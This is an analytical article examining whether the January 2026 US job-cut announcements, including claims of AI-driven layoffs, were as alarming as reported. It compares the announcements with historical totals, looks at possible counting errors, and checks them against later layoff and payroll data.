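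The consultancy Oxford Economics made this argument on 7 January 2026, a month before the January total came out. It suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". NewsNation's *AI isn’t behind most layoffs* reports that Ben May, the consultancy's director of global macro research, gave the example of a company pointing to new technology instead of past overhiring. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the consultancy's argument that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand.

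The evidence for this case was mostly about whether AI was replacing many workers at all. If it were, output per worker should have been growing faster, but generally it wasn't. Oxford Economics' *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026) conceded that this could change quickly, and that some jobs did seem to be disappearing in vulnerable sectors. Slow productivity growth makes it less likely that AI caused many layoffs, but it is weak evidence of why a particular company mentioned AI.

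Oxford Economics also pointed out that employers had blamed AI for only 4.5% of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025. This is odd evidence for the AI-washing argument, because more companies would probably have blamed AI if it were an easy way to please investors.

Many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to do the work, according to *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester. J. P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst, spent months asking companies whether they had a mature system that could replace the people they were dismissing. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he said in IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*.

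That sounds more like an analyst's impression than a survey result, and Gownder's test is strict. Block said a smaller team could do more with AI tools, which doesn't require a system that can take over anyone's whole job. But his answer casts serious doubt on any company's claim to have automated the work already.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton business school, told Lichtenberg that many companies don't claim this in their announcements, only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said, and he added that they mention AI because they think investors want to hear it. His description fits the plans that Allstate and Procter & Gamble announced in November 2026 quite well.

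Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, partly agreed with the sceptics. Fortune (2026) reported that in February he said there was "some AI washing", in which companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and also "some real displacement". He didn't know the proportions. His remark about AI washing is more credible because he sells AI to employers and has an interest in persuading them that it can do people's work. But he also benefits if AI companies aren't blamed for every layoff.

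Of the January announcements, Dow's is the most likely case of AI washing, because its industry's long slump gave it another reason to cut jobs. UPS and Amazon did not blame AI. Employers cited AI for 7,624 cuts, about 7% of the January total, so even if every one of those explanations was false, AI washing can't be the reason the total was so high.

### Overhiring after the pandemic

Sceptics most often cite overhiring as the motive, and the Challenger count offers some support. Employers announced 321,970 job cuts in 2021 and 363,824 in 2022, the two lowest annual totals since 1990. They also announced well over a million planned hires a year. Companies that were hiring quickly and dismissing few people could easily have ended up with more staff than they needed once growth slowed.

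Many companies that hired too many people in 2021 evidently noticed soon afterwards. Employers announced 154,329 cuts in the last quarter of 2022, more than in the previous two quarters combined, and the total for 2023 was almost double that for 2022. By January 2026, a company that overhired in 2021 had had more than four years to correct the mistake. It could have dismissed the extra staff or made much of the reduction by not replacing people who left.

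Some companies, apparently including Amazon, took that long anyway. Attrition is also slow when workers stay because they see few openings elsewhere, as many did in 2025. Overhiring is therefore a plausible reason for some of the January cuts, but it becomes less plausible with each passing year.

It is also too easy to accuse a company of overhiring in the pandemic, because any company that cuts jobs had more people than it wanted. Showing that it overhired requires comparing its staff with its sales before, during and after the pandemic, and accusers rarely make that comparison.

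### How investors reacted

The AI-washing argument depends heavily on how investors react to job cuts. Cappelli recalled research on companies that announced "phantom layoffs", which they never carried out, because news of layoffs used to raise share prices. He said this stopped working a few decades ago, once investors realised what was happening.

Recent evidence suggests that investors don't reward AI-related layoffs much. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts compared public companies' recent layoff announcements with their earnings reports and share prices. Most of the increase in announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reported that these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. *Companies who cut jobs for 'efficiency' underperforming market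 rivals, Goldman finds* (HR Grapevine, 2025) described the 2% as a shortfall against the wider market. That would be less alarming, since a share can lag a rising market without losing value.

The analysts thought investors didn't believe the companies. Debt, interest costs and capital spending had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at similar companies in the same industries, and profits had grown more slowly. Their real reason for cutting jobs may have been to save money.

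This is the best evidence that companies engage in AI washing, because it shows that many had an ordinary financial reason to cut. It is also evidence against the idea that investors reward them for it. Companies may still have done it if executives overestimated how readily investors would believe them. Clifford reported that shares fell further at companies that cited restructuring, so talking about technology may have limited the damage. But the companies that cited restructuring may have been in worse shape to begin with.

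Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, found a similar result over a longer period. He and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. He wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that it was negative or negligible in more than half of the cases. Announcements of AI investment did not reliably raise share prices either. Block, whose shares jumped, was an exception.

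In a cruder test, CNBC followed 23 companies in the S&P 500 share index that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement. Those 13 had lost about 25% on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). This count shows very little, because 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time if each had an even chance of rising or falling. Share prices also respond to a lot of other news over weeks or months, and the count did not adjust for movements in the wider market.

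The Goldman and Ma studies cast doubt on Andy Challenger's remark about the market, at least for companies that mention AI while cutting jobs. But executives would still have a motive if they believed in the reward, and one conspicuous success like Block's may have influenced them more than an average close to zero.

### Companies that hired people back

Rehiring after AI-related cuts, which sceptics often cite, is weaker evidence of AI-washing than it appears. It suggests that the company sincerely expected AI to do the work and was wrong. A company that used AI as an excuse to cut surplus staff would have no reason to want them back.

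Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had boasted that AI could replace human workers. Clifford reported that in May 2025 he ended a hiring freeze he had justified by citing AI, and said customers should always be able to reach a person. He acknowledged that Klarna had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, an Associated Press article (Bussewitz, 2026). Klarna had used the chatbot for real work, so it had automated too much rather than used AI as a pretext. It also reversed a hiring freeze, not a layoff.

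Ford's case has become more dramatic in the retelling. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had put about 350 veteran engineers to work on quality after its automated systems fell short. Charles Poon, a vice-president, said "Mistakenly we thought that by just introducing artificial intelligence" Ford would get a high-quality product. Illingworth (2026), who quotes him in *The Work AI Handed Back*, wrote that Ford had let its veteran engineers go and then put 350 of them back. But according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford assembled the group over three years, and it includes people newly hired or promoted as well as former employees. Bussewitz reported that Ford also said AI had been an important part of its quality gains. These accounts do not show that Ford announced layoffs because of AI and then reversed them.

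Bussewitz wrote that it was hard to know how common such reversals were. Several surveys offer figures, and the most startling comes from SHL, a company that sells employment tests. It reported that employers had replaced 19.1% of its American respondents with AI and later asked them to return. The online survey covered 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

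The 19.1% figure cannot be right for the country as a whole. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19.1% of them would be some 30 million people, more than 140 times the number of cuts that Challenger's firm has listed under AI since 2023. Many respondents probably counted much milder effects, such as a change in their duties. The headline of *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) gave the figure as nearly 20% of the workers whom AI had replaced, which is a different claim about a far smaller group.

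Other surveys report less extreme figures. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reported that in some studies about a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Forrester reported that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. An employer can regret a decision without reversing it, so these percentages don't measure rehiring.

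Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, often without announcing it. This is a forecast, although people sometimes repeat it as a finding. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* adds that the jobs will return "offshore or at lower wages", which would support the AI-washing argument much better than Klarna or Ford does. A company that blames AI for dismissing 500 people and then hires 500 abroad for less has moved the work to save money. Showing that this was common would require matching AI-related cuts with later hiring in other countries, which is difficult because companies seldom announce this hiring.

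### Mixed motives and the cost of blaming AI

A company can exaggerate the part AI played in its cuts and still have automated some of the work. Suppose a company eliminates 1,000 jobs, 700 because orders have fallen and 300 because new AI software does the work. If it tells investors that AI is the reason for the cuts, it misleads them about 700 jobs but is right about the other 300. Challenger, Gray & Christmas would probably list all 1,000 under AI. A sceptic who learned that orders had fallen would also be wrong to count none.

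Ma found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment, and that some companies cut staff first to free up money for AI, which makes AI more than a pretext. He also cited an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. That makes sweeping claims about automation hard to believe, but the other 10% may have seen real gains, and only a small minority of employers blamed AI for job cuts in January.

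Blaming AI for layoffs also has drawbacks. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews in general. Companies whose staff felt better about AI tended to be more productive, though this may be because productive companies have happier staff. Ma concluded that AI-related layoffs turn employees against the technology and cancel out some of its benefits.

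Glassdoor's economists found the same change in mood. Some 81% of reviews that mentioned AI were positive in 2019 and only 43% in 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. The consulting firm Mercer found that the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%, Quartz reported. Neither figure isolates the effect of layoffs, but a company that blames AI for job cuts signals to its remaining staff that their fears are justified.

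AI is a less convenient explanation than sceptics assume, because it leaves staff unhappy and investors mostly unimpressed. Some companies also cut jobs without citing it. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, cut 1,700 jobs in January while reporting strong results, and its finance chief said the aim was to reduce layers of management and let engineers do their work, according to Quartz. Amazon gave much the same reason that month. Both could be frank about having too many managers because business was good. Companies with high debts and disappointing profits, like those in the Goldman Sachs analysis, are probably more tempted to blame AI.

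## Whether the January total was as alarming as it looked

The January total looked alarming mainly because of two comparisons at the top of the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report. Employers had announced more job cuts than in any January since 2009, and 118% more than in January 2025. Both comparisons match the published figures. But Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026) called 2009 "the depths of the Great Recession", and readers could easily suppose that 2026 had begun the same way.

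### The Januaries since 2009

Employers announced 241,749 job cuts in January 2009, more than twice as many as in January 2026. *Job Cuts Hit 77,770 In February 2023; Highest YTD Since 2009* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2023) reports another 186,350 cuts in February 2009. The total for that first quarter was 578,510. In 2026, the monthly total fell to 48,307 in February, and the first-quarter total was 217,362, only 5% above the first-quarter average since 1989.

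| January | Announced cuts | January 2026 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 241,749 | 55% lower |
| 2022 | 19,064 | 469% higher |
| 2023 | 102,943 | 5% higher |
| 2024 | 82,307 | 32% higher |
| 2025 | 49,795 | 118% higher |
| 2026 | 108,435 | |

The January totals missing from the table were all lower than 2023's 102,943. *Jan ’23 Recession or Correction?* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2023) reported that this was the highest January total since 2009, so every January from 2010 to 2022 must have been lower.

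Employers announced 5,492 more job cuts in January 2026 than in January 2023, which previously had the highest January total since 2009. If the firm had recorded 24,000 cuts at UPS instead of the maximum of 30,000, January 2023 would still have the highest total.

Andy Challenger's comments in 2023 were also similar to his 2026 comments. He said companies were "preparing for an economic slowdown". No slump like that of 2009 followed, and unemployment has stayed below 5% since September 2021, Inland News Today reported. One earlier case proves little about 2026, but it shows that a January total can be the highest since 2009 without a recession causing it.

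JPMorgan warned on the day the report came out that the reference to 2009 "could be misleading on the severity". In its note, quoted in *The job market is off to a rocky start this year*, the bank described January as much more similar to recent Januaries. The bank was right, because the January 2026 total was 133,314 below that of January 2009 but only 58,640 above that of January 2025, the lowest January total of the previous three years.

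January 2026 looks less alarming beside recent Januaries than it does beside those of the 2010s. From 2010 to 2019, employers announced an average of about 50,000 cuts a month in the first quarter, less than half the January 2026 total. The start of 2026 resembled that of 2023, but 2023 also began badly by the standards of the 2010s.

The record also depends on counting January alone. Employers announced 215,309 cuts from November 2025 to January 2026, fewer than the 223,429 announced in the same three months of 2022–23. The three-month total was still 47% higher than a year earlier, so the increase from 2025 was not just due to companies delaying announcements until after the holidays.

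The total was the highest for a January since 2009, but employers announced more cuts in February, March and October of 2025, and over 400,000 a month in the second quarter of 2020. Some coverage presented it as a record for any month. Semafor's *US layoffs in January hit highest monthly record since 2009* (2026) reported that employers had cut more jobs than in "any period since 2009", and that Amazon, UPS and Dow had fired more than 100,000 workers. The three companies accounted for about 50,500 of the January cuts, and most of the affected workers were still in their jobs.

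### Why the increase was 118%

January 2025 was a low starting point, with 49,795 cuts, 40% fewer than in January 2024 and less than half the number in January 2023. The January 2026 total was 38% above the average of 78,348 for the three Januaries from 2023 to 2025. This is probably a fairer measure of the increase than the 118% rise from January 2025, because it depends less on one quiet month.

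Still, 49,795 is almost exactly the number of cuts employers announced in an average first-quarter month during the 2010s. The large percentage increase therefore reflects the difference between an ordinary month and a high one, although two other recent Januaries were also high.

The timing of the federal cuts made the comparison with January 2025 more misleading. They began to dominate the monthly count in February 2025, when it rose to 172,017, and it reached 275,240 in March. The year-on-year increase had therefore become a decrease by the end of February 2026, when employers had announced 156,742 cuts for the year, 29% fewer than in the first two months of 2025.

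Although the January total was the highest for that month since 2009, the combined total for January and February 2026 was the lowest for those months since 2022, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). The federal cuts can't explain all of this, because the totals for the same months of 2023 (180,713) and 2024 (166,945) were also higher.

Blumenfeld reported that, through the end of November, January still had the highest total of any month in 2026, but was one of only three months in which employers announced more cuts than a year earlier. The total for the first 11 months was down 41% from the same period in 2025. Much of that fall reflects the end of the federal cuts. Removing the two federal categories from the 2025 figure reduces the decline to about 19%.

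A monthly total is also a poor measure of how many employers are cutting jobs. In its report for October 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas said it had tracked nearly 450 separate plans that month, compared with roughly 350 in March. Yet the March total was 80% higher, because the federal government accounted for so much of it. The firm didn't say how many plans it tracked in January 2026. That number would have been a better guide than the total to whether the cuts were spreading through the economy.

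### Amazon's October cuts

The firm may already have counted Amazon's January cuts in October, by recording 30,000 job cuts at the company that month instead of 14,000. Reuters reported the 30,000 figure on 27 October 2025, citing unnamed sources. Amazon announced the 14,000 figure the next day, according to Fortune (2025).

The state table, like the October totals for technology and AI, fits an entry of 30,000 better than one of 14,000. The firm recorded 40,108 cuts in Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters. An entry of 30,000 leaves 10,108 for the rest of the state, while an entry of 14,000 leaves 26,108. Even 10,108 is high compared with Washington's average of about 4,200 a month in the first nine months of 2025, but 26,108 would require another very large announcement.

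All three signs would come from the same entry, so they are not independent. A second big technology company in Washington that cut about 16,000 jobs and cited AI would explain them equally well. But CFO Dive named the other companies with massive layoffs that month as Target, Paramount, UPS and Charter Communications, and none of them fits that description.

John Challenger was also still talking about a possible 30,000 job cuts nine days after Amazon gave its own figure, according to *Layoffs rise to recession-like levels through October, new report says* (Bhattarai, 2025). Challenger's firm most likely counted 30,000, though only its records could confirm this.

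Amazon's explanation of the October round was also ambiguous, which may be why the firm apparently listed it under AI. Beth Galetti told staff that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon needed fewer layers to move quickly, but a spokesperson then told CFO Dive that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of the cuts.

#### Which month a correction would change

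If Amazon's 16,000 job cuts were counted in both October and January, the mistake would be in the October figure, because Amazon did announce them in January. The January total would therefore still be the highest for that month since 2009. Removing the cuts from October would lower that month's total from 153,074 to 137,074 and the 2025 total to 1,190,374, which would still be the seventh highest annual total since 1989.

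People who had followed the October reports about Amazon already expected the company's 16,000 January cuts, so only about 92,000 of the month's cuts could have surprised them. That is a good reason to be less alarmed by the January total, though not to revise it.

Subtracting 16,000 from the January 2026 total would put it below the January 2023 total, but that total may include a similar overlap. Carpenter (2023) reported in *Big Tech is ringing in 2023 with thousands of layoffs* that Amazon had just raised its planned cuts to 18,000. If the firm counting the cuts had already included Amazon's earlier figure in 2022 and then entered all 18,000 in January 2023, that month's total was also too high. It makes little sense to correct only one of the two totals.

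The UPS cuts pose a related problem, but again mainly for October. Reuters left the company's 48,000 cuts out of its October tally because the figure dated from the start of 2025, according to The Daily Star's *US companies announced over 25,000 job cuts this month*. Challenger, Gray & Christmas seems to have put nearly all of them in October, since it recorded 46,710 cuts in Georgia that month. UPS had forecast about 20,000 cuts earlier in the year, so Challenger may also have counted some of those jobs twice.

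The firm also appears to have moved UPS from warehousing to transportation. In October it recorded 47,878 cuts in warehousing and 215 in transportation, so it must have counted UPS under warehousing then. In January it counted UPS under transportation. This helps explain why, by November 2026, announced cuts for the year were up 172% in transportation and down 77% in warehousing. Those changes reflect where the firm counted UPS more than conditions in either industry.

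### The hospital figure

The firm may have miscounted 13,965 cuts at Trinity Health by applying a 10.5% cut in one department to the whole workforce. This possible error is more serious because it would change the January total itself.

Trinity declined to say how many employees would be affected, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trinity Health cuts revenue cycle workforce by 10.5%*, and a spokesperson could not confirm how many were in Michigan, according to WGVU News' *Trinity Health to lay off over 10% of Revenue Cycle workforce* (2026). Because Trinity never published a figure, anyone who wanted one for a national count had to estimate it. The only headcount in most of the coverage was the 133,000 for all of Trinity, which could explain the mistake.

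#### How many jobs Trinity probably cut

The Iowa figures are the best clue to the true size. The changes affected just over 140 workers there, according to The Gazette's *MercyOne hospital in Mason City laying off 34 employees* (2026): 67 at a hospital in Des Moines, 34 at one in Mason City and 40 at a clinic that was closing in Ottumwa. The department had staff in 15 states, and if each lost as many jobs as Iowa, the total would be about 2,100.

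That rough calculation could be too high. If 2,100 jobs were 10.5% of the department, it employed about 20,000 people, or 15% of everyone at Trinity, which is a lot for billing. A reorganisation in 2019 suggests a smaller department. Trinity moved its billing for 22 states to three sites in the Midwest that year, which affected 1,200 billing workers nationwide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trinity Health restructures billing and IT; nearly 200 Philadelphia-area jobs impacted* (2019). But 10.5% of 1,200 is only 126, fewer than the jobs lost in Iowa alone, so the department must have been larger than that by 2026.

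If the firm made this mistake, the January 2026 total was not the highest for a January since 2009. Without the 13,965 cuts attributed to Trinity, the total falls to 94,470. Trinity's real cuts would have to exceed 8,473 to bring it back above the January 2023 total. If Trinity cut 10.5% of its billing department, that department would need more than 80,000 people, about three-fifths of Trinity's workforce.

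#### Whether another employer could explain it

*7 hospital, health system layoffs in January*, from Becker's ASC Review, lists no employer that fits the alternative explanation, that another health care employer in Michigan announced about 14,000 cuts. Apart from Trinity's, the largest cut it gives a number for was 265 positions at a hospital in Pomona, California. Three of the others were about 100 or fewer, and one was somewhat more than 100. The seventh employer, a medical centre in Buffalo, planned to lay off about 3% of its staff.

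The list covers hospitals and health systems, so it could have missed a manufacturer of health products. But a real cut of 14,000 would have been the third largest of the month, three times the size of Dow's. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* attributed almost half of the total to Amazon, UPS and Dow. Reporters are unlikely to have overlooked an employer with larger cuts than Dow's.

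Later reporting on Trinity also fits a small cut better than a huge one. When Trinity announced a second round of layoffs later in 2026, affecting 557 technology workers, Healthcare Dive still put its workforce at 133,000. The article reported fewer hospitals and states than the January coverage, so at least some of its details were new. But this is only weak evidence, because the headcount may have been out of date.

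Michigan's total fits less easily, because Trinity and Dow would leave only 1,249 cuts for all other employers in the state. General Motors had permanently laid off 1,140 workers at its electric-vehicle plant in Detroit, according to IBTimes UK's *GM's 'Factory of the Future' Cuts to Half Capacity*, and the January table lists 1,100 cuts under the expiry of the electric-vehicle tax credit. If those were the GM jobs, the remaining employers in Michigan announced only about 150 cuts in total.

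That is possible, since Indiana had just 263 cuts that month, but only if Michigan had unusually few outside three employers. Otherwise, one of these guesses is wrong. GM's cuts may also have caused a small double count. Manufacturing Dive reported that GM had announced about 1,200 of them in advance, to take effect on 5 January, and the firm's October table already had 5,146 cuts under the same tax-credit heading.

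The Trinity explanation is more likely than not, because it accounts for odd figures in the tables for industries, states and reasons, and no other employer is known to fit. But it rests on arithmetic alone. Nobody has confirmed that the firm entered 13,965, and a single line from its records could disprove the explanation.

### What the corrections would do to the record

The table below compares each possible correction with the 102,943 cuts of January 2023. Trinity's range runs from the 141 jobs known in Iowa to the rough national estimate of 2,115.

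| Possible correction | January 2026 total | Compared with January 2023 | Should it change January? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108,435 | 5,492 higher | |
| Remove 1,100 at GM | 107,335 | 4,392 higher | Yes, if the firm had counted them in October |
| Remove 16,000 at Amazon | 92,435 | 10,508 lower | No, Amazon announced them in January |
| Replace 13,965 at Trinity with 141 to 2,115 | 94,611 to 96,585 | 6,358 to 8,332 lower | Yes, if the firm misapplied the percentage |

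Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes corrections. In its December 2025 report, the firm said it had mistakenly compared 11 months of 2025 with all 12 months of 2024, and it gave the correct percentage. Any reader could find that error from the published tables, but an error in the entry for one unnamed employer is much harder for outsiders to spot.

The firm did not revise the hospital figure. Its health care total through February was 19,228, or 2,121 more than it had reported for January alone. In December 2026 Blumenfeld still described the 7,345 health care cuts in November as the most since January. That could not be true if the firm had replaced the Trinity entry with a figure in the range above. The firm may have checked the entry and stood by it, or nobody may have asked about it.

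January would still be unusual without the record. Even with the Trinity correction, employers announced at least 90% more cuts than in January 2025 and 15% more than in January 2024. But the correction would remove most of the increase in health care, the only industry where the rise did not seem to come from one or two large companies.

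## Whether the announcements foretold actual layoffs

The January 2026 announcements matter most if they were an early sign that many more people would lose their jobs. Menzie Chinn, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, tested that idea in February and concluded that layoffs would probably rise, but by October layoffs were lower than they had been in February.

### Why announcements might predict layoffs

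Companies usually announce job cuts before anyone leaves. Amazon gave most of its affected US employees 90 days to find another role, so those who didn't find one would have left around the end of April, three months after Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted them.

Announcements may also reflect conditions that affect employers that don't announce cuts. If large companies cut jobs because orders are falling, their suppliers are probably losing orders too, so 100,000 announced cuts could come before a much larger rise in layoffs.

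This second link matters more, because the announced cuts are too few to move the national figures by themselves. If employers had carried out all 108,435 January cuts as US layoffs over three months, they would have added about 36,000 a month, or 2%, to a JOLTS estimate of roughly 1.7 million. That estimate often moves by more than 2% for no clear reason. The true addition was smaller. Excluding the 30,000 positions at UPS, which relied mostly on attrition and buyouts, and the 14,000 or so that Challenger may have miscounted at Trinity Health leaves about 64,500 cuts, or 21,500 a month.

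### Why many announced cuts never appear as layoffs

Official layoff counts would exclude many of the announced cuts even if companies carried them out in full. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would count a UPS driver who took $150,000 to leave as a quit or a retirement. It also does not count it as a layoff when a company eliminates a position by not replacing someone who left. Its survey covers only the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so it misses any Amazon and Dow cuts made abroad.

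Long timetables further weaken the link between announcements and layoffs. Dow's programme runs through 2027 and Procter & Gamble's to 2030, so their layoffs may be too spread out to notice in any one quarter. Employers can also change their minds, as the federal government did with 3,972 layoffs in early 2025.

Most layoffs also happen without an announcement that reaches the national press. Private employers laid off or discharged 1.58 million people in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. About 1.24 million of them, or 78%, worked at sites with fewer than 250 employees, and only 20,000 worked at sites with 5,000 or more. The figures are grouped by the size of the workplace rather than the company, so a layoff at a small UPS depot would count in one of the smaller size groups. Challenger counted 33,429 announced cuts that month, equal to about 2% of all layoffs and discharges.

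In the same tables, about 662,000 of the July layoffs, or 42%, were at sites with fewer than 50 employees, usually too few to require a WARN notice.

For the layoffs they cover, WARN notices should be a better predictor than press releases, which may give only a worldwide total and a distant year.

### Chinn's test

In *Layoff Announcements*, an Econbrowser post prompted by the January total, Chinn asked whether announced cuts help to predict layoffs. He compared quarterly Challenger data with the JOLTS series on layoffs and discharges.

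Only the JOLTS series was already seasonally adjusted, so Chinn adjusted the announcements with the US Census Bureau's X-13 program. The unadjusted data seemed to show a closer link, but he thought relying on them would be "kind of cheating" because announcements are so seasonal. After the adjustment, he found it hard to tell from a chart whether announcements came before layoffs.

He then ran a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger. The test starts with a forecast of layoffs based only on their own past, then checks whether adding past announcements improves it. With a single earlier quarter, the equation would be:

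layoffs this quarter = a + b × layoffs last quarter + c × announced cuts last quarter + error

If past announcements do not help predict layoffs, c is zero. Chinn rejected that possibility at the 1% level, meaning that a result at least as strong as his would occur less than 1% of the time if c were zero. He concluded that "we should expect rising layoffs going into 2026".

The name of the test is misleading, because the test can show that announcements help predict layoffs but not that they cause them, just as a falling barometer can help predict rain without causing it.

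Chinn sensibly left out the pandemic. In spring 2020 many businesses closed almost at once and dismissed people without announcing anything first. The numbers were also so extreme that a few quarters could have determined the result.

#### How much the result can support

Chinn's post does not report the size of the effect. A predictor can be statistically significant at the 1% level and still improve the forecast only slightly, so the test doesn't show whether to expect 20,000 extra layoffs or 200,000.

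The comparison also covers only about 25 years, because JOLTS began in December 2000, and it includes just two recessions once the pandemic is removed. Announcements and layoffs both rose sharply in the second, in 2008 and 2009. Those quarters may account for much of the statistical link, which would make it less useful for predicting the smaller changes in layoffs in an ordinary year.

Chinn's data ended with the last quarter of 2025, when employers announced 259,948 cuts, so the forecast did not depend on the January total. He pointed out that the rise had begun before January.

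Part of that rise was a poor guide to future layoffs. It included most of the 48,000 positions that UPS disclosed in October. Many of those had presumably been cut by then, so the announcement could not give early warning of them. The rise also included perhaps 16,000 cuts at Amazon that the company did not announce until January. Together, the UPS and Amazon cuts could make up almost a quarter of the total.

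### Layoffs and claims after January

Layoffs did not rise much in 2026, and by the autumn they were falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1.8 million layoffs in December 2025. Its first estimate for January, published on 13 March, was 1.6 million. Its estimate for February was 1.7 million, which it described as unchanged, so it had evidently revised January upwards.

Layoffs then rose to 1.8 million in May and June, according to the bureau's August release. This is the best evidence for Chinn's forecast, since layoffs were slightly higher than at the start of the year and the increase followed a burst of announcements. But they had only returned to their December level.

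The increase also didn't last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put layoffs at 1.7 million in July and, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), 1.6 million in September. They fell to 1.567 million in October, Carter (2026) reported in *Job Market*. The bureau's estimate for October 2025 had been 1.9 million. The bureau has since made its annual revision, so the two October figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap of about 300,000 is hard to explain by revisions alone.

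Initial claims for unemployment benefits show a similar pattern, in data that extend a month further. They fell to 181,000 in the last full week of November, the fewest since May 1969, when the American labour force was about half its present size. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) quoted Thomas Simons of the financial firm Jefferies, who said that seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving and called the number "good, but difficult to trust".

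The four-week average of jobless claims, which is less sensitive to a single holiday, was 194,000, compared with 212,250 at the end of January. A chart in Brown (2026), *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*, shows that the average had mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022.

ABC News also reported that claims had not exceeded 230,000 in any week of 2026, so the Labor Department must have revised down the 231,000 it first reported for the last week of January.

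Revelio Labs estimated a 64% rise in workers receiving layoff notices in January, but that rise was no better than the announcements at predicting layoffs. With 60 days' notice, most of those workers would have left in March or early April. Jobless claims stayed low through the spring, and payrolls grew in both March and April.

Job openings also recovered after falling to 6.54 million in December. Carter reported that they reached 7.739 million in October, the most since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the October openings, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). Both had been among the industries with the largest declines in December, so the weakness that seemed to support a gloomy reading of the January cuts had largely reversed.

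### Payrolls and unemployment

The first official evidence came on 11 February, six days after the Challenger report. The BLS estimated that employers had added 130,000 jobs in January, twice the 65,000 forecasters expected, and that unemployment had slipped from 4.4% to 4.3%. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *January jobs report shows 130,000 new jobs, slightly lower unemployment* (2026) reported that private employers added 172,000 jobs, including 124,000 in health care. Announced job cuts in health care had just reached their highest level since April 2020.

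In the same release, the BLS cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. ABC News later put the monthly average for that year at 9,700. Employers who planned their January cuts in late 2025 had therefore been through a weaker year than the official data showed at the time. This makes their caution easier to understand, though it doesn't mean they were right about 2026.

The table shows the Challenger count beside the official figures as of early December, after revisions. The official figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects them from the BLS. The participation rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

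| Month | Announced cuts | Change in payrolls | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 35,553 | −17,000 | 4.4% | 62.4% |
| January 2026 | 108,435 | +160,000 | 4.3% | 62.1% |
| February | 48,307 | −156,000 | 4.4% | 62.0% |
| March | 60,620 | +214,000 | 4.3% | 61.9% |
| April | 83,387 | +148,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| May | 97,006 | +63,000 | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| June | 45,849 | +31,000 | 4.2% | 61.5% |
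| July | 33,429 | −10,000 | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| August | 52,881 | +186,000 | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| September | 43,281 | +3,000 | 4.2% | 61.8% |
| October | 43,994 | +144,000 | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| November | 75,321 | −6,000 | 4.0% | 61.8% |

Payrolls grew by 777,000 over the 11 months, or about 71,000 a month. That is slow by past standards but far better than 2025.

Payrolls fell by 156,000 in February, the worst result of the year, but the decline appears to have come from weaker hiring rather than the job cuts announced in January. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' JOLTS data, layoffs were unchanged that month, while hires fell from 5.3 million to 4.8 million. Payrolls more than recovered the loss in March.

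J.P. Morgan's strategists made a better forecast than Chinn did. In February they expected hiring to stay modest and unemployment to peak at about 4.5%, with some improvement later in the year. Unemployment never went above 4.4%.

#### How payrolls and unemployment both fell in November

In November payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%. The two figures come from different surveys, so they can disagree by chance. The payroll change was also tiny, and the BLS called payrolls "essentially unchanged", a description repeated in Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). On the same day, the BLS lowered its estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, a revision almost ten times as large as the November loss.

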